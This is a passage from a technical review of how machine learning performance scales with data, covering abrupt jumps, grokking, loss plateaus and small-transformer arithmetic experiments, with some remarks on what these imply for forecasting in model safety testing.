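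Here $a$ is the position on the horizontal axis, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ rises from 0 to 1. The loss on token $i$ starts on a plateau, falls by $\Delta_i$ and settles at $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$. The midpoint of the fall, $\tau_i$, is the token's learning time, and $\lambda_i$ sets how sharply the loss falls.

The next step was to calculate how fast each token's loss was falling at each point. This gives a "learning pulse", which is close to zero everywhere except around $\tau_i$. When Wang and colleagues lined up the pulses at their centres, early and late tokens had pulses of much the same shape, and they averaged these into a single typical pulse, $g$. They also counted how many tokens had each learning time, which gives a distribution $p(\tau)$. Combining the two gives the speed at which the average loss falls:

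$$-\frac{dL}{da} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(a-\tau)\,d\tau$$

Average loss falls faster when more tokens are going through their drop. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the loss curve this way, and it closely matched the measured one. The models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, and this distribution of learning times was itself close to a power law.

Average loss can fall smoothly even when the loss on each token drops in a single step. Suppose a validation set has 100 tokens, and the loss on each one is 5 until the model learns it and 1 afterwards. With each doubling of the data, the model learns about a fifth of the remaining tokens.

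| Doublings of the data | Tokens still at a loss of 5 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 80 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 64 | 3.56 |
| 3 | 51 | 3.04 |
| 4 | 41 | 2.64 |

The average follows a power law with a floor of 1, although no single token improves gradually. Novikov's model of learning has the same structure, with whole situations in place of tokens.

Wang and colleagues found this pattern in one model with 1.5 billion parameters over the course of training, across 50 runs with between 1 and 35 billion tokens of data, and across 60 runs with models of different sizes. The 50 runs come closest to a data scaling curve for fine-tuning, but they were all pretraining runs on general text.

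A good sigmoid fit doesn't prove that learning is abrupt, because a sigmoid with a small $\lambda_i$ is a gentle slope. The individual loss curves are better evidence. In three runs with different seeds, the loss on the same token dropped at about the same time. Baherwani and colleagues saw much more variation between seeds. Their models were smaller, and they found that larger models acquired abilities more reliably.

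If fine-tuning works the same way, performance on a task will improve smoothly when the model learns the task's tokens at widely different times, and will jump when the tokens all depend on the same missing skill and so are learned at about the same time.

Even the loss on a single token can hide more than one jump. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the test examples by the shape of their loss curves. The groups corresponded to the position of the digit in the answer. To find the skill of carrying, they also had to split each change in loss by the direction in which the model's weights had moved. Predicting one digit can require both carrying and the skill specific to that digit's position, and the model may learn them at different times.

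### Averaging over tasks

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, shows the same effect for whole tasks. It involves no fine-tuning, and instead plots AI agents' performance against the hours they spend working on a problem with feedback. Five models each made three 12-hour runs on each of 134 tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific analysis and formal mathematics.

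The curves for single tasks varied widely. Some rose steadily, while others had long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs or setbacks. Averaged over all 134 tasks, each model's score followed a smooth curve:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

$S_{\max}$ is the highest score the model approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time when it reaches half that score, and $\beta$ sets the steepness. The fit explained at least 99.7% of the variation for every model. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average score over the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point out of 100. The fitting error shrank steadily as the researchers averaged over more tasks.

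The scoring partly explains both patterns. *EdgeBench* fits its curves to each agent's best score so far, which never falls and stays flat until the agent beats its own record. This produces plateaus and steps in a single run even if the agent's underlying skill is growing steadily, and keeps setbacks out of the average. Still, the paper describes real discoveries behind the steps in its case study of one run, in which an agent reconstructed a gravitational-wave signal. During one hour, the agent found that a single part of the analysis was holding it back, and its score on that part rose from 64 to 89.

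An accurate forecast of the average doesn't help safety testing much if the concern is one particular task. A developer could predict a model's mean score on a hundred hacking challenges to within a point and still be unable to predict when it would solve the hardest one.

### Averaging over seeds

Chance differences between runs can also create or hide a jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from random weights to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds. Some seeds gave a smooth curve as model size increased and others gave a jump. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers than those in training and one that had not. As models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score, which a researcher with a single run is likely to see,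 jumped.

Zhao and colleagues' other experiment is the closest in this debate to a fine-tuning study. They took the pretrained model Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most runs scored close to 0% because the models didn't produce a valid choice. At 10%, some runs were still near 0% while others scored 25% (the rate for guessing) or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better. The two groups at 10% also appeared when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so using accuracy as the metric did not create them. But much of the jump came from learning the answer format, and unlike ordinary fine-tuning, the experiment began by resetting two layers, which removed part of what the model already knew.

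### A checklist for reading a reported jump

- Metric: does the jump remain when the same answers get partial credit, and does it appear in the loss? It also matters how many curves the researchers looked through. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations, and a few of those could show a jump by chance.
- Averaging: is the curve for one task and one run, or for a mean over many? A smooth mean should be split up before anyone concludes that nothing jumps.
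- Axis: does it show fine-tuning examples, training steps, model size or pretraining loss? A logarithmic scale can also change how abrupt a rise looks, although when Wei replotted one well-known example on an ordinary scale, the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there.
- Spacing: how far apart are the points on either side of the jump? If one dataset is ten times larger than the next, the plot can't distinguish a sudden change from a steady climb between them.
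- Seeds: how many runs are there at each point? If half of all runs at some dataset size would succeed, three runs will all fail one time in eight. Badly chosen training settings can distort a curve in a similar way. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, pretrained small models and could not see the smooth scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. With 256 combinations, the law was clear.

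## Controlled experiments: arithmetic and algorithmic tasks learned from scratch

The clearest breaks in data scaling curves come from small models that start with random weights and learn one exact task, usually a kind of arithmetic. These models take little compute to train, so researchers can repeat a run at many dataset sizes and with many seeds. But most of these runs are not fine-tuning. A model with random weights has to learn everything from its training examples, including what the digits mean, while a pretrained model has usually seen a great deal of arithmetic already. Researchers can therefore use these experiments to study how a curve can break, but not to estimate how often this happens in fine-tuning.

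### Modular addition

In modular addition, the model gets two numbers and has to give their sum, which wraps round to zero at a fixed number called the modulus. With a modulus of 97, 60 + 50 gives 13. The 9,409 possible questions form a table with 97 rows and 97 columns. Researchers train the model on some of the cells and test it on the rest.

Power and colleagues studied this task and about ten similar ones. They gave each number its own arbitrary symbol, so the model started with no information that 5 comes after 4. Their best-known result, the delay of nearly a million steps on division, is an extreme case. To show how late generalisation can begin, they switched off weight decay, a setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. They left it on in most of their other experiments. On one task, weight decay more than halved the number of examples the model needed, compared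 with most of the other settings.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained models on only 20% of the addition table modulo 97, or 1,882 examples, because models that see larger shares generalise without the grokking delay.

Power and colleagues also plotted data scaling curves by training for up to 100,000 steps on different shares of each table. Operations such as addition, where the order of the two numbers doesn't matter, tended to need less data than related ones such as subtraction. On one task, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, the model never generalised, even with 95% of the table, and memorised its examples as if the answers were random. So adding data doesn't always improve generalisation on an exact task, at least within that many steps.

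### Addition as a table with missing cells

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a 10.6-million-parameter transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) from random weights on ordinary decimal addition. Accuracy on two-digit addition jumped to nearly perfect at about 1,500 training examples, out of 10,000 possible questions.

Their explanation is that the addition table has a very simple structure, called rank 2. Every row is a weighted sum of the same two rows. In symbols, if $u$ is the column of numbers to be added and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the table is

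$$M = u\mathbf{1}^T + \mathbf{1}u^T$$

Someone who knows that a table has rank 2, but not that it shows addition, can fill in missing cells from the others. Here is a small example:

| + | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **2** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **3** | 4 | 5 | ? | ? |
| **4** | ? | 6 | ? | ? |

The third row must equal $a$ times the first row plus $b$ times the second. Its two known cells give $2a + 3b = 4$ and $3a + 4b = 5$, so $a = -1$ and $b = 2$. The missing cells are then $-4 + 2 \times 5 = 6$ and $-5 + 2 \times 6 = 7$, which are the correct values.

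The fourth row has only one known cell, which gives $3a + 4b = 6$. Many pairs satisfy this equation, so one more known cell would be needed to determine the row. For example, $a = 2$ and $b = 0$ give 4, 6, 8, 10, while $a = -2$ and $b = 3$ give the correct answer, 5, 6, 7, 8.

A large table with randomly chosen known cells has no complete rows, but a missing cell can still be worked out if it belongs to a block of three rows and three columns whose other eight cells are known. Each cell in a 100 by 100 table belongs to about 23.5 million blocks of this size. With 500 known cells, a missing cell has an average of 0.001 blocks in which the other eight cells are all known. The average rises to 0.2 with 1,000 known cells and to 6 with 1,500. Each newly filled cell also completes further blocks, which allows more cells to be filled. This method would recover almost nothing from 500 cells but usually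 the entire table from 1,500.

Lee and colleagues gave the transformer's training cells to a standard algorithm for completing rank-2 tables. The algorithm and the transformer both became nearly perfect at about 1,500 examples. The match is striking, but they compared the two on only one size of table, so it is weak evidence that the transformer was doing anything like matrix completion.

Further tests showed that the transformer wasn't learning addition by matrix completion. A matrix-completion algorithm can't fill in a row of the addition table that has no known cells, so it can never add a number that is missing from the training data. Lee and colleagues removed 500 randomly chosen numbers from the training data for three-digit addition, and a model that wrote its answers in reverse still got essentially every question about those numbers right. The transformer reads numbers digit by digit,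 so it can apply what it has learned about a 7 in the tens place to a number it has never seen.

The transformer did worse when its training data lacked a digit in one position. A model that had never seen a 5 in the ones place correctly answered 66% of questions with a 5 there, compared with 99.9% for a model trained on all digits. A model trained on one-digit and three-digit addition could not do two-digit addition at all. The transformer learned something more general than a table of numbers but less general than the procedure children learn at school. The matrix account doesn't describe how the transformer adds, but it shows that data on an exact task can go from nearly useless to sufficient over a narrow range of dataset sizes.

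### How the answer format moves the jump

The model's accuracy on three-digit addition depended heavily on the order of the answer's digits in the training examples. With the usual order, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85%, even with 10,000 examples. Lee and colleagues also trained the model with the digits of each answer reversed, so that 128 + 367 gave 594 instead of 495. Between 1,000 and 4,000 of these examples, the model went from being unable to add to adding almost perfectly.

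Reversing helps because a language model writes its answer from left to right. To write the first digit of an ordinary answer, it must take every digit of both numbers into account. For example, changing 499 + 500 to 499 + 501 changes the first digit of the answer from 9 to 1. In reverse, the model starts with the ones digit, which depends on only two digits. Each later digit depends on two more digits and a carry.

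All-or-nothing scoring can't explain a jump this large. If loss per token followed a power law with an exponent of 0.5, two doublings of the data could raise the exact-match score by at most 25 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues also trained models on examples that included the intermediate steps. The short version gave the digit sums and carries, and the long version described every step.

| Format | Examples needed for perfect addition | Tokens per example | Total tokens |
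|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not reached with 10,000 | 13 | over 130,000 |
| Reversed | about 4,000 or more | 15 | 60,000 or more |
| Short working | 2,000 | 64 | 128,000 |
| Long working | 1,000 | 281 | 281,000 |

Detailed working reduced the number of examples needed but increased the total number of tokens. Reversed answers needed the fewest tokens. Whether one format is more "data-efficient" than another therefore depends on whether data is measured in examples or tokens.

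The advantage grew as the numbers lengthened to 10 digits, because the model needed more and more examples with ordinary notation but about the same number as before with the other formats. When Lee and colleagues made the working incorrect by replacing the digit sums and carries with random digits, the model needed more examples but eventually reached full accuracy.

Writing out intermediate steps helps only if each step is easy for the model. In subtraction, one version of the steps began by comparing the two numbers and swapping them if the second was larger. It performed far worse than a version that subtracted digit by digit and corrected the result at the end, and most of its errors came from the comparison. For sines and square roots, where the intermediate steps involve powers or division, writing them out helped much less.

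For multiplication, however, Lee and colleagues found that reversing the answer was not particularly effective. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), which tracked accuracy over training steps, may help explain why. Models that multiplied a 40-digit number by a single digit learned the answer's digits from both ends at once, whatever order they wrote them in.

Multiplication also seems to need more data. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) compares model designs on 4,000 three-digit addition questions (0.4% of all possible ones) but on 30,000 multiplication questions (3%). When examples were scarce, the design with a "logical mask" was the most accurate on both tasks. So the amount of data a model needs depends on its design as well as on the task and the answer format.

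### The critical dataset size

A simple way to study the critical dataset size is to keep the training method fixed and change only the number of examples. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) did this for addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible questions. They trained a one-layer transformer from random weights and used the full training set at every step, so adding examples didn't increase the number of training steps.

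The model always memorised its training examples within about 500 steps. With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, accuracy on new questions never reached 50%. At the critical size, roughly 2,000 examples, accuracy reached 100% after about 3,500 steps. With much more data, this took only about 500 steps, so the model memorised and generalised at almost the same time.

The data scaling curve therefore jumps somewhere between 1,500 and about 2,000 examples if every run lasts at least 3,500 steps, and at a larger dataset size if every run stops after 1,000 steps.

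The critical size depends on more than the task. Two thousand examples are about 16% of the table for modulus 113, and the models in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* learned from 20% of the table for modulus 97. But Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, saw no generalisation at 25% or less on very similar tasks. Their transformer also had one layer, but they used a different loss function and different optimiser settings.

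### Chance near the threshold

Most of these experiments use only a few seeds, but *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) used at least ten for most conditions. The model had 11,856 parameters and so little pretraining (500,000 tokens of text) that it still scored at chance on standard tests. Ootani fine-tuned it to calculate $ab + cd$ modulo 10, where each letter is a single digit, and counted a run as successful if the model got at least 70% of new questions right.

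| Share of the 10,000 questions used for training | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| about 8% | 0 of 10 |
| 20% | 4 of 10 |
| 30% | 10 of 10 |

Someone who tried only the smallest dataset might have concluded that the task was too hard for such a small model. But these runs limited the number of passes through the data, not the number of steps, so the larger datasets also allowed longer training.

The threshold was usually lower when there were fewer possible answers. With 20% of the questions, all ten runs succeeded for modulus 8. But this pattern isn't reliable, since on a smaller task with 30% of the questions, all ten runs succeeded for modulus 6 and none for modulus 5.

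Near the threshold, tiny differences can determine whether a run succeeds. Ootani repeated 300 runs with the same seeds but a different number of processor threads, which changes only how the computer rounds its calculations. Of these, 49 switched between success and failure, although the overall success rate stayed about the same. A single run close to the threshold is therefore weak evidence of where the threshold is.

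### Text classification changes more gradually

Zhu and colleagues also looked for a critical size in text classification, using models that had to decide whether IMDB film reviews or Yelp business reviews were positive or negative. To produce grokking on these tasks, they multiplied the model's initial random weights by ten and used weak weight decay, which slows generalisation. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had already induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks.

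On IMDB, accuracy on new reviews stayed near 50%, the rate for guessing, for about 350,000 training steps and then rose suddenly to about 87%. But the data scaling curve was gradual. Models trained on too little data still reached about 67%, and accuracy climbed towards 80% as the dataset grew. On Yelp, cutting the 352,232 training reviews to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about 5%.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the change is smoother because the datasets are larger and language is less regular than arithmetic. Partial knowledge also helps much more with classifying reviews than with arithmetic. A model that has learned only that "dull" is usually negative can beat guessing, but memorising a few sums doesn't help a model solve a new one unless it has found some of the structure that connects them.

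The unusual starting weights make it hard to apply this result to fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues say they would struggle to induce grokking in large language models with their method. Under the same settings, larger models also needed more reviews than smaller ones to reach a given accuracy, the opposite of what researchers usually find in language modelling.

### Learning below the threshold

A model can learn from less data if another model has already learned a related task. In distillation, a "student" model learns to match a "teacher" model's output probabilities, often alongside the correct answers. Singh and colleagues first trained a teacher on 35% of the table for addition or subtraction modulo 113, then trained students on the same operation modulo 107.

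The student failed to generalise from 20% of the new table without a teacher, even after 30,000 iterations, but generalised quickly with one. The teacher had learned a different table, so it can't have helped merely by supplying missing answers. Singh and colleagues had the student match the teacher's output at the operation symbol, which the model reads before the modulus, to transfer what the two tasks had in common.

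In an experiment closer to fine-tuning, they continued training the modulus-113 model on modulus 107. It learned the new task quickly but forgot the old one unless they added distillation. When the new data was below the critical size, the related skill removed most of the plateau but left a small jump at the end, with accuracy reaching about 92% early on and then jumping to 100% after about 28,000 steps.

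Lee and colleagues found a similar benefit from related skills. A model that could already add numbers of a certain length needed 1,000 to 5,000 examples of the new length to learn to add numbers one digit longer, if it used reversed answers or written working. With ordinary notation, the number of examples needed grew with each extra digit.

If a developer's safety trial finds that a model learns nothing from a small dataset, someone might still succeed with the same amount of data by using a more capable model or one trained on a related task. Finding out how far this applies to models with broad pretraining would need separate experiments.

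### What happens inside the model during a plateau

A model can keep changing while its loss curve is flat. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained one-layer transformers from random weights on several simple tasks. In the main task, the model reads 16 numbers, copies the first, and then gives the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For an input that begins 3, 5, 9, the output begins 3, 8, 14.

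They generated new examples for every step, so the model had nothing to memorise and this was not grokking. They also kept the size of the training updates constant. Stopping a run at any step was therefore the same as training on only the examples seen by then, so the training curve is also a data scaling curve.

The model quickly learned to copy the first number, but loss on the rest stayed high. It also began to repeat itself, and within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its output numbers were the same as the next one. Its internal representations of different positions became almost identical too. A transformer represents each position in the text as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Gopalani and Hu measured the similarity between these vectors on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction, and the average rose to about 0.95.

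Meanwhile, the model was learning which input numbers to use. Attention determines how much a transformer draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. In this task, each sum depends on only two input numbers, so the right pattern is to attend to those two. Between steps 50 and 150, before the sudden drop in loss, attention to the right numbers increased steadily while loss barely fell.

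Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention directly to test whether it controlled the plateau. When they multiplied the attention to the right numbers by ten, the model learned faster and repeated itself less. When they reduced it, the plateau lasted longer. They also froze the attention and embedding weights from a trained model and retrained the rest from scratch, which removed the plateau. Doing the same with the other main part of the network didn't help. This is good evidence that slow learning of attention caused the plateau in this task. It doesn't explain why attention is slow to learn, a question that theories of sparse attention address.

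The same features appear in language models, but only very early in pretraining. In OLMo-2 7B, the average similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. A fully pretrained model is long past this stage when fine-tuning begins, so its internal state during a fine-tuning plateau may be quite different. To measure progress in attention, researchers also need to know the right pattern in advance, and they rarely do outside simple tasks.

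A similar change appeared in an earlier experiment on matrix completion itself. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a four-layer transformer to fill in rank-2 tables of seven rows and seven columns, with about 30% of the cells hidden. At first, the model copied the visible cells and put values close to zero in the hidden ones. Around step 15,000, the loss dropped suddenly and the model began to fill in the hidden cells accurately. After the drop, some parts of its attention picked out cells in the same row and others picked out cells in the same column.

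In the experiments on decimal addition, all the examples came from one table, and the model had seen too few of that table's cells before the jump. Here, each example was a new table that usually had enough visible cells from the start. The plateau therefore came from the time the model took to learn a general method for completing tables. A shortage of data and slow learning can both produce a flat curve followed by a jump, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which is responsible.

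### When twenty times more training barely helps

Some flat stretches don't end when training continues. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained models about the same size as Lee and colleagues' on all four arithmetic operations, with the working written out. Unlike most models in this section, Kasliwal's had first trained on Wikipedia text for 20,000 steps, so the arithmetic stage was a small-scale form of fine-tuning.

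After 5,000 steps of arithmetic training, the two best designs got 56–60% of additions and 76–84% of subtractions right, but no multiplications or divisions. After 100,000 steps, both scored 100% on addition and subtraction but only 8% on multiplication and division. The longer runs also used an extended version of the training data, so the number of steps was not the only difference. The test had 25 questions per operation, so 8% means two correct answers. Each design was run with only one seed.

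Much of the problem was how the working was written out. The original division format made the model guess large multiples of the divisor. Kasliwal replaced it with ordinary long division, one digit at a time, and arranged the training data in stages from easy to hard. After 30,000 steps, one model correctly answered 86.7% of 300 divisions by a single digit, but only 9% of divisions by a two-digit number. A model of the same design had reached just 4% with staged training and the old format.

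The model had lost the new skill by step 50,000, when its accuracy on single-digit divisors had fallen from 86.7% to zero. This happened after the training program reached the end of its data and returned to the first stage, which contained only addition and subtraction.

Multiplication failed at a different point. For 983 × 43, the model worked out all six partial products correctly but added them up to 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step. Kasliwal suggests adding them two at a time, but did not test this.

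Even the way a program loads the data can produce a flat result. In one early experiment, Kasliwal put each problem in its own 256-token block and filled the rest with blanks, which left the model with far fewer useful tokens per step. Overall accuracy after 5,000 steps was 1%, compared with 40% when problems were packed together without gaps. A developer who saw only the low score could easily have concluded that the model could not learn arithmetic.

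## Theory: which properties of a task predict a plateau and a jump

To predict which tasks will show a sudden jump in performance, a developer needs to know what causes the plateau before it. Theorists have proposed several causes, mostly using toy models simple enough to solve on paper. Some involve too few examples and others too few training steps, so the right response to a trial run that shows no improvement depends on the cause.

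### Tasks that need every component

Suppose a model has to learn the 50 commands of an unfamiliar programming language. Each training example shows one command, chosen at random, and one example is enough for the model to learn that command. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after someone who buys packets at random until they have a full set of coupons. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses a setup like this to illustrate how steady learning can end in sudden generalisation.

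Let $K$ be the number of components. When the model has seen $i$ of them, the next example shows a new one with probability $(K-i)/K$, so the average wait for a new one is $K/(K-i)$ examples. Adding up the waits from the first component to the last gives

$$\frac{K}{K}+\frac{K}{K-1}+\dots+\frac{K}{1}=K\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{K}\right)=K H_K$$

where $H_K$ is shorthand for the sum in brackets. For 50 commands, $H_K$ is about 4.5, so seeing them all takes 225 examples on average. The first 25 commands take only 34 examples, while the last one alone takes 50.

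How the score changes depends on how many commands each test question needs. The chance that $D$ random examples include all of $m$ particular commands is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m}(-1)^j\binom{m}{j}\left(1-\frac{j}{K}\right)^{D}$$

The sum starts at 1, subtracts the chance of missing each command, and then corrects for datasets that miss several. With $K = 50$ it gives:

| Training examples | Question needs one command | Question needs five | Question needs all 50 |
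|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 10% | about 0% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% | 0.02% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% | 7% |
| 200 | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 99% | 89% |
| 400 | almost 100% | 99.8% | 98% |

The model learns the same things in all three columns. If the test scores each command separately, performance rises early and then flattens. If every question requires all 50 commands, a model that has seen 87% of them still scores almost zero. On that test, doubling the data from 150 to 300 examples adds 82 percentage points, far more than exact-match scoring could produce if the loss followed an ordinary power law.

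Even this climb looks gradual only because the table averages over many random datasets. If a single dataset grows one example at a time, the score jumps from zero to 100% when the last missing command appears. The position of the jump has a standard deviation of 62 examples, so two developers who each collect 200 examples could easily get opposite results. With more components, the position varies less relative to its average. For 5,000 components, the jump comes after about 45,500 examples on average, with a standard deviation of 6,400, or 14% of the average instead of 28%.

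Real components are rarely equally common. If one command appears in only one example in 1,000, the model will need 1,000 examples on average to see it once, however quickly it learns the other 49. This delays success on questions that need all 50 commands, but hardly affects an average over separate commands. Donoway and colleagues make the same point with a second toy model, in which learning a rule that lowers the loss by $\Delta$ on a share $\pi$ of inputs lowers the average loss by only $\pi\Delta$. Such gains add up smoothly, so a large number of components predicts a jump only if single questions need many of them at once.

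In a related theory, the model must also learn to combine its skills. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, treat skills as points in a network, with two skills linked once they have appeared together often enough in the training text. They assume that a model can combine any two skills connected by a chain of links. In a large random network, nearly all clusters of linked skills stay tiny while the average skill has fewer than one link. At 1.5 links per skill, the biggest cluster contains 58% of the skills, and at two links it contains 80%. The share of pairs that the model can combine therefore rises from almost nothing to 34% and then 63%. Advanced skills need more joint appearances before they link, so the theory predicts several plateaus, one after another. It describes what happens as computing power grows, which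 raises both model size and the amount of data, so it applies more naturally to pretraining than to fine-tuning.

The coupon-collector account makes two predictions that a developer could test. A dataset with one example of each command should work as well as a random dataset several times larger. And if the developer leaves out one command, accuracy on questions that need it should stay at zero however much other data the model gets. Lee and colleagues' addition experiments contradict a strict version of the second prediction, because the model could often handle a digit in a position where it had never seen that digit. Networks also usually need to see a component more than once, which would move the jump to a larger dataset. Donoway and colleagues present the account as a conceptual illustration, not a description of how networks learn.

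### Weak early signal

A model can also get stuck when its data contains everything it needs, because it has not yet learned which parts of the input matter. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simple task. The model reads a sequence of $T$ random vectors, each of $d$ numbers, and must apply a fixed calculation to the last one. At first it spreads its attention evenly, so the last vector gets only $1/T$ of the total. The model also has to learn the calculation.

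It can't easily learn either part without the other. While attention is spread out, the irrelevant vectors drown out the information about the calculation. And until the model knows something about the calculation, attending to the right vector doesn't lower the loss, so training doesn't increase that attention. Let $w$ measure how much of the calculation the model has learned, and let $\Delta a$ measure how strongly it favours the last vector. Both start at zero, and early in training they grow at the rates

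$$\dot{w}\approx\frac{1+\Delta a}{T\sqrt{d}},\qquad \dot{\Delta a}\approx\frac{w}{T\sqrt{d}}$$

At the very start, $w$ grows slowly and $\Delta a$ doesn't grow at all. Each then speeds up the other, so growth becomes exponential and the loss drops suddenly. The time until the loss has fallen by a fraction $\varepsilon$ is

$$t_{\text{plateau}}\propto T\sqrt{d}\,\ln\!\left(\varepsilon\,T\sqrt{d}\right)$$

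Simulations of the toy model matched this closely. The plateau grew almost in proportion to the input length $T$ and to the square root of $d$. The theory assumes unlimited data, so the plateau reflects too few training steps rather than too few distinct examples.

Repetition shortens the plateau. If the relevant vector appears $B$ times in each sequence, the model gives it $B$ times as much attention from the start, and the plateau is about $B$ times shorter. Reusing one vector across many sequences also helps, because the model can learn the calculation for that vector first and then use that calculation to find the right position. On a task where the model had to look up a symbol's partner in a list of pairs, repetition within a sequence made learning up to four times faster, and repetition across sequences made it up to twice as fast. But with too much repetition, the model learned shortcuts,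 such as picking the most frequent answer, that failed on ordinary sequences.

The exact law depends on the model and how it is trained. In a standard two-layer transformer, the plateau grew with $T^{0.80}$ and $d^{1.29}$. Replacing the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) with a simpler one made the plateau much longer. On the lookup task, the plateau grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made it nearly five times longer. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that this exponent is large because the model has to learn two attention patterns together.

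Baherwani and colleagues tested a task with even less early guidance. The model reads a row of bits and produces a new row, where each bit shows whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. A model that attends to all but one of the right bits can't do better than guessing, because the missing bit changes the answer half the time. With eight input bits, the model learned every version of the task. With 16, it struggled most when each answer depended on about half of them. With 32, it almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps, except when each answer depended on a single bit or on all of them.

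This fits the number of patterns the model might have to consider. There are 70 ways to choose four bits out of eight, 12,870 to choose eight out of 16, and about 600 million to choose 16 out of 32, but only 32 ways to choose one bit out of 32 and one way to choose all 32. So a task is not always harder when fewer parts of the input matter.

In another of their experiments, the model had to predict rows of coloured cells, where each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells per row the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. Changing the number of possible rules or colours did not affect the length of the plateau. In this task, the size of the input would therefore give a developer a better warning of a plateau than the complexity of the rule.

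If the model is stuck because it can't find the relevant positions, directing its attention to them should remove the plateau. Baherwani and colleagues tested this by nudging attention towards the right cells, and the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every row length. Gopalani and Hu's experiments on attention gave a similar result.

The most relevant evidence for language models comes from Baherwani and colleagues, who took attention patterns from the first Pythia checkpoint that could do a task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 attention heads (the units that each control where the model attends) recovered most of the improvement. Chance still affected when a model learned those patterns. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, while some of the smaller models never did. The larger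 models may have done better because they have more heads, each with a separate chance of learning a useful pattern. This would fit the experiments on the artificial tasks, where models with more heads learned faster.

These checkpoints come from pretraining, and the tasks were simple. A fully pretrained model already has attention patterns for common operations such as copying, so in fine-tuning, a weak early signal should matter most when a task needs an unfamiliar pattern in a long input. A developer who doesn't know which pattern the task needs could test whether a weak early signal causes the plateau by shortening the prompts without changing the task. If the plateau doesn't shrink, it probably has another cause.

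### When a rule becomes cheaper than memorising

Grokking needs a different explanation, because the model has already fitted its training examples when the plateau begins. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that two mechanisms compete in the model, one that memorises the examples and one that follows the general rule. Both can fit the training examples, but they need weights of different sizes.

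With weight decay, training minimises

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. More confident answers lower the first term but usually require larger weights, which raise the second. A mechanism is "efficient" if it gives confident answers with small weights, and training gradually shifts weight towards the more efficient of the two.

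Memorising takes more of the network's resources as the dataset grows, because the network has to store each new example. Following the rule takes the same amount however many examples there are. Suppose memorising takes 4 units per 100 examples and the rule always takes 60 units. With 1,000 examples, memorising takes only 40 units, so the network memorises, but with 3,000 it would take 120, so the network follows the rule instead. The critical dataset size in this invented case is 1,500 examples, where both take 60 units.

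This explains the threshold but not the delay, which arises because the network learns to memorise faster than it learns the rule. Varma and colleagues checked this with a simple simulation. When the rule was more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When they made the rule less efficient, test loss never fell. When the network learned both at the same speed, test loss fell immediately.

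They then tested the theory on one-layer transformers trained from random weights to add modulo 113. To measure how large the weights must be to memorise a dataset, they trained networks on random answers, where there was no rule to find. These networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while networks that had learned the rule needed weights of the same size at every dataset size.

The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table until they answered every question correctly, then continued training on a small part of it. Below a certain dataset size, accuracy on the rest of the table fell almost to zero, an effect they call "ungrokking". The change from high to low accuracy was sharp and occurred at almost the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay, as the theory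 predicted. Of their experiments, this one is closest to fine-tuning because it starts from a trained network. If the same thing happens in larger models, long fine-tuning on a small dataset could replace a general skill with memorised answers.

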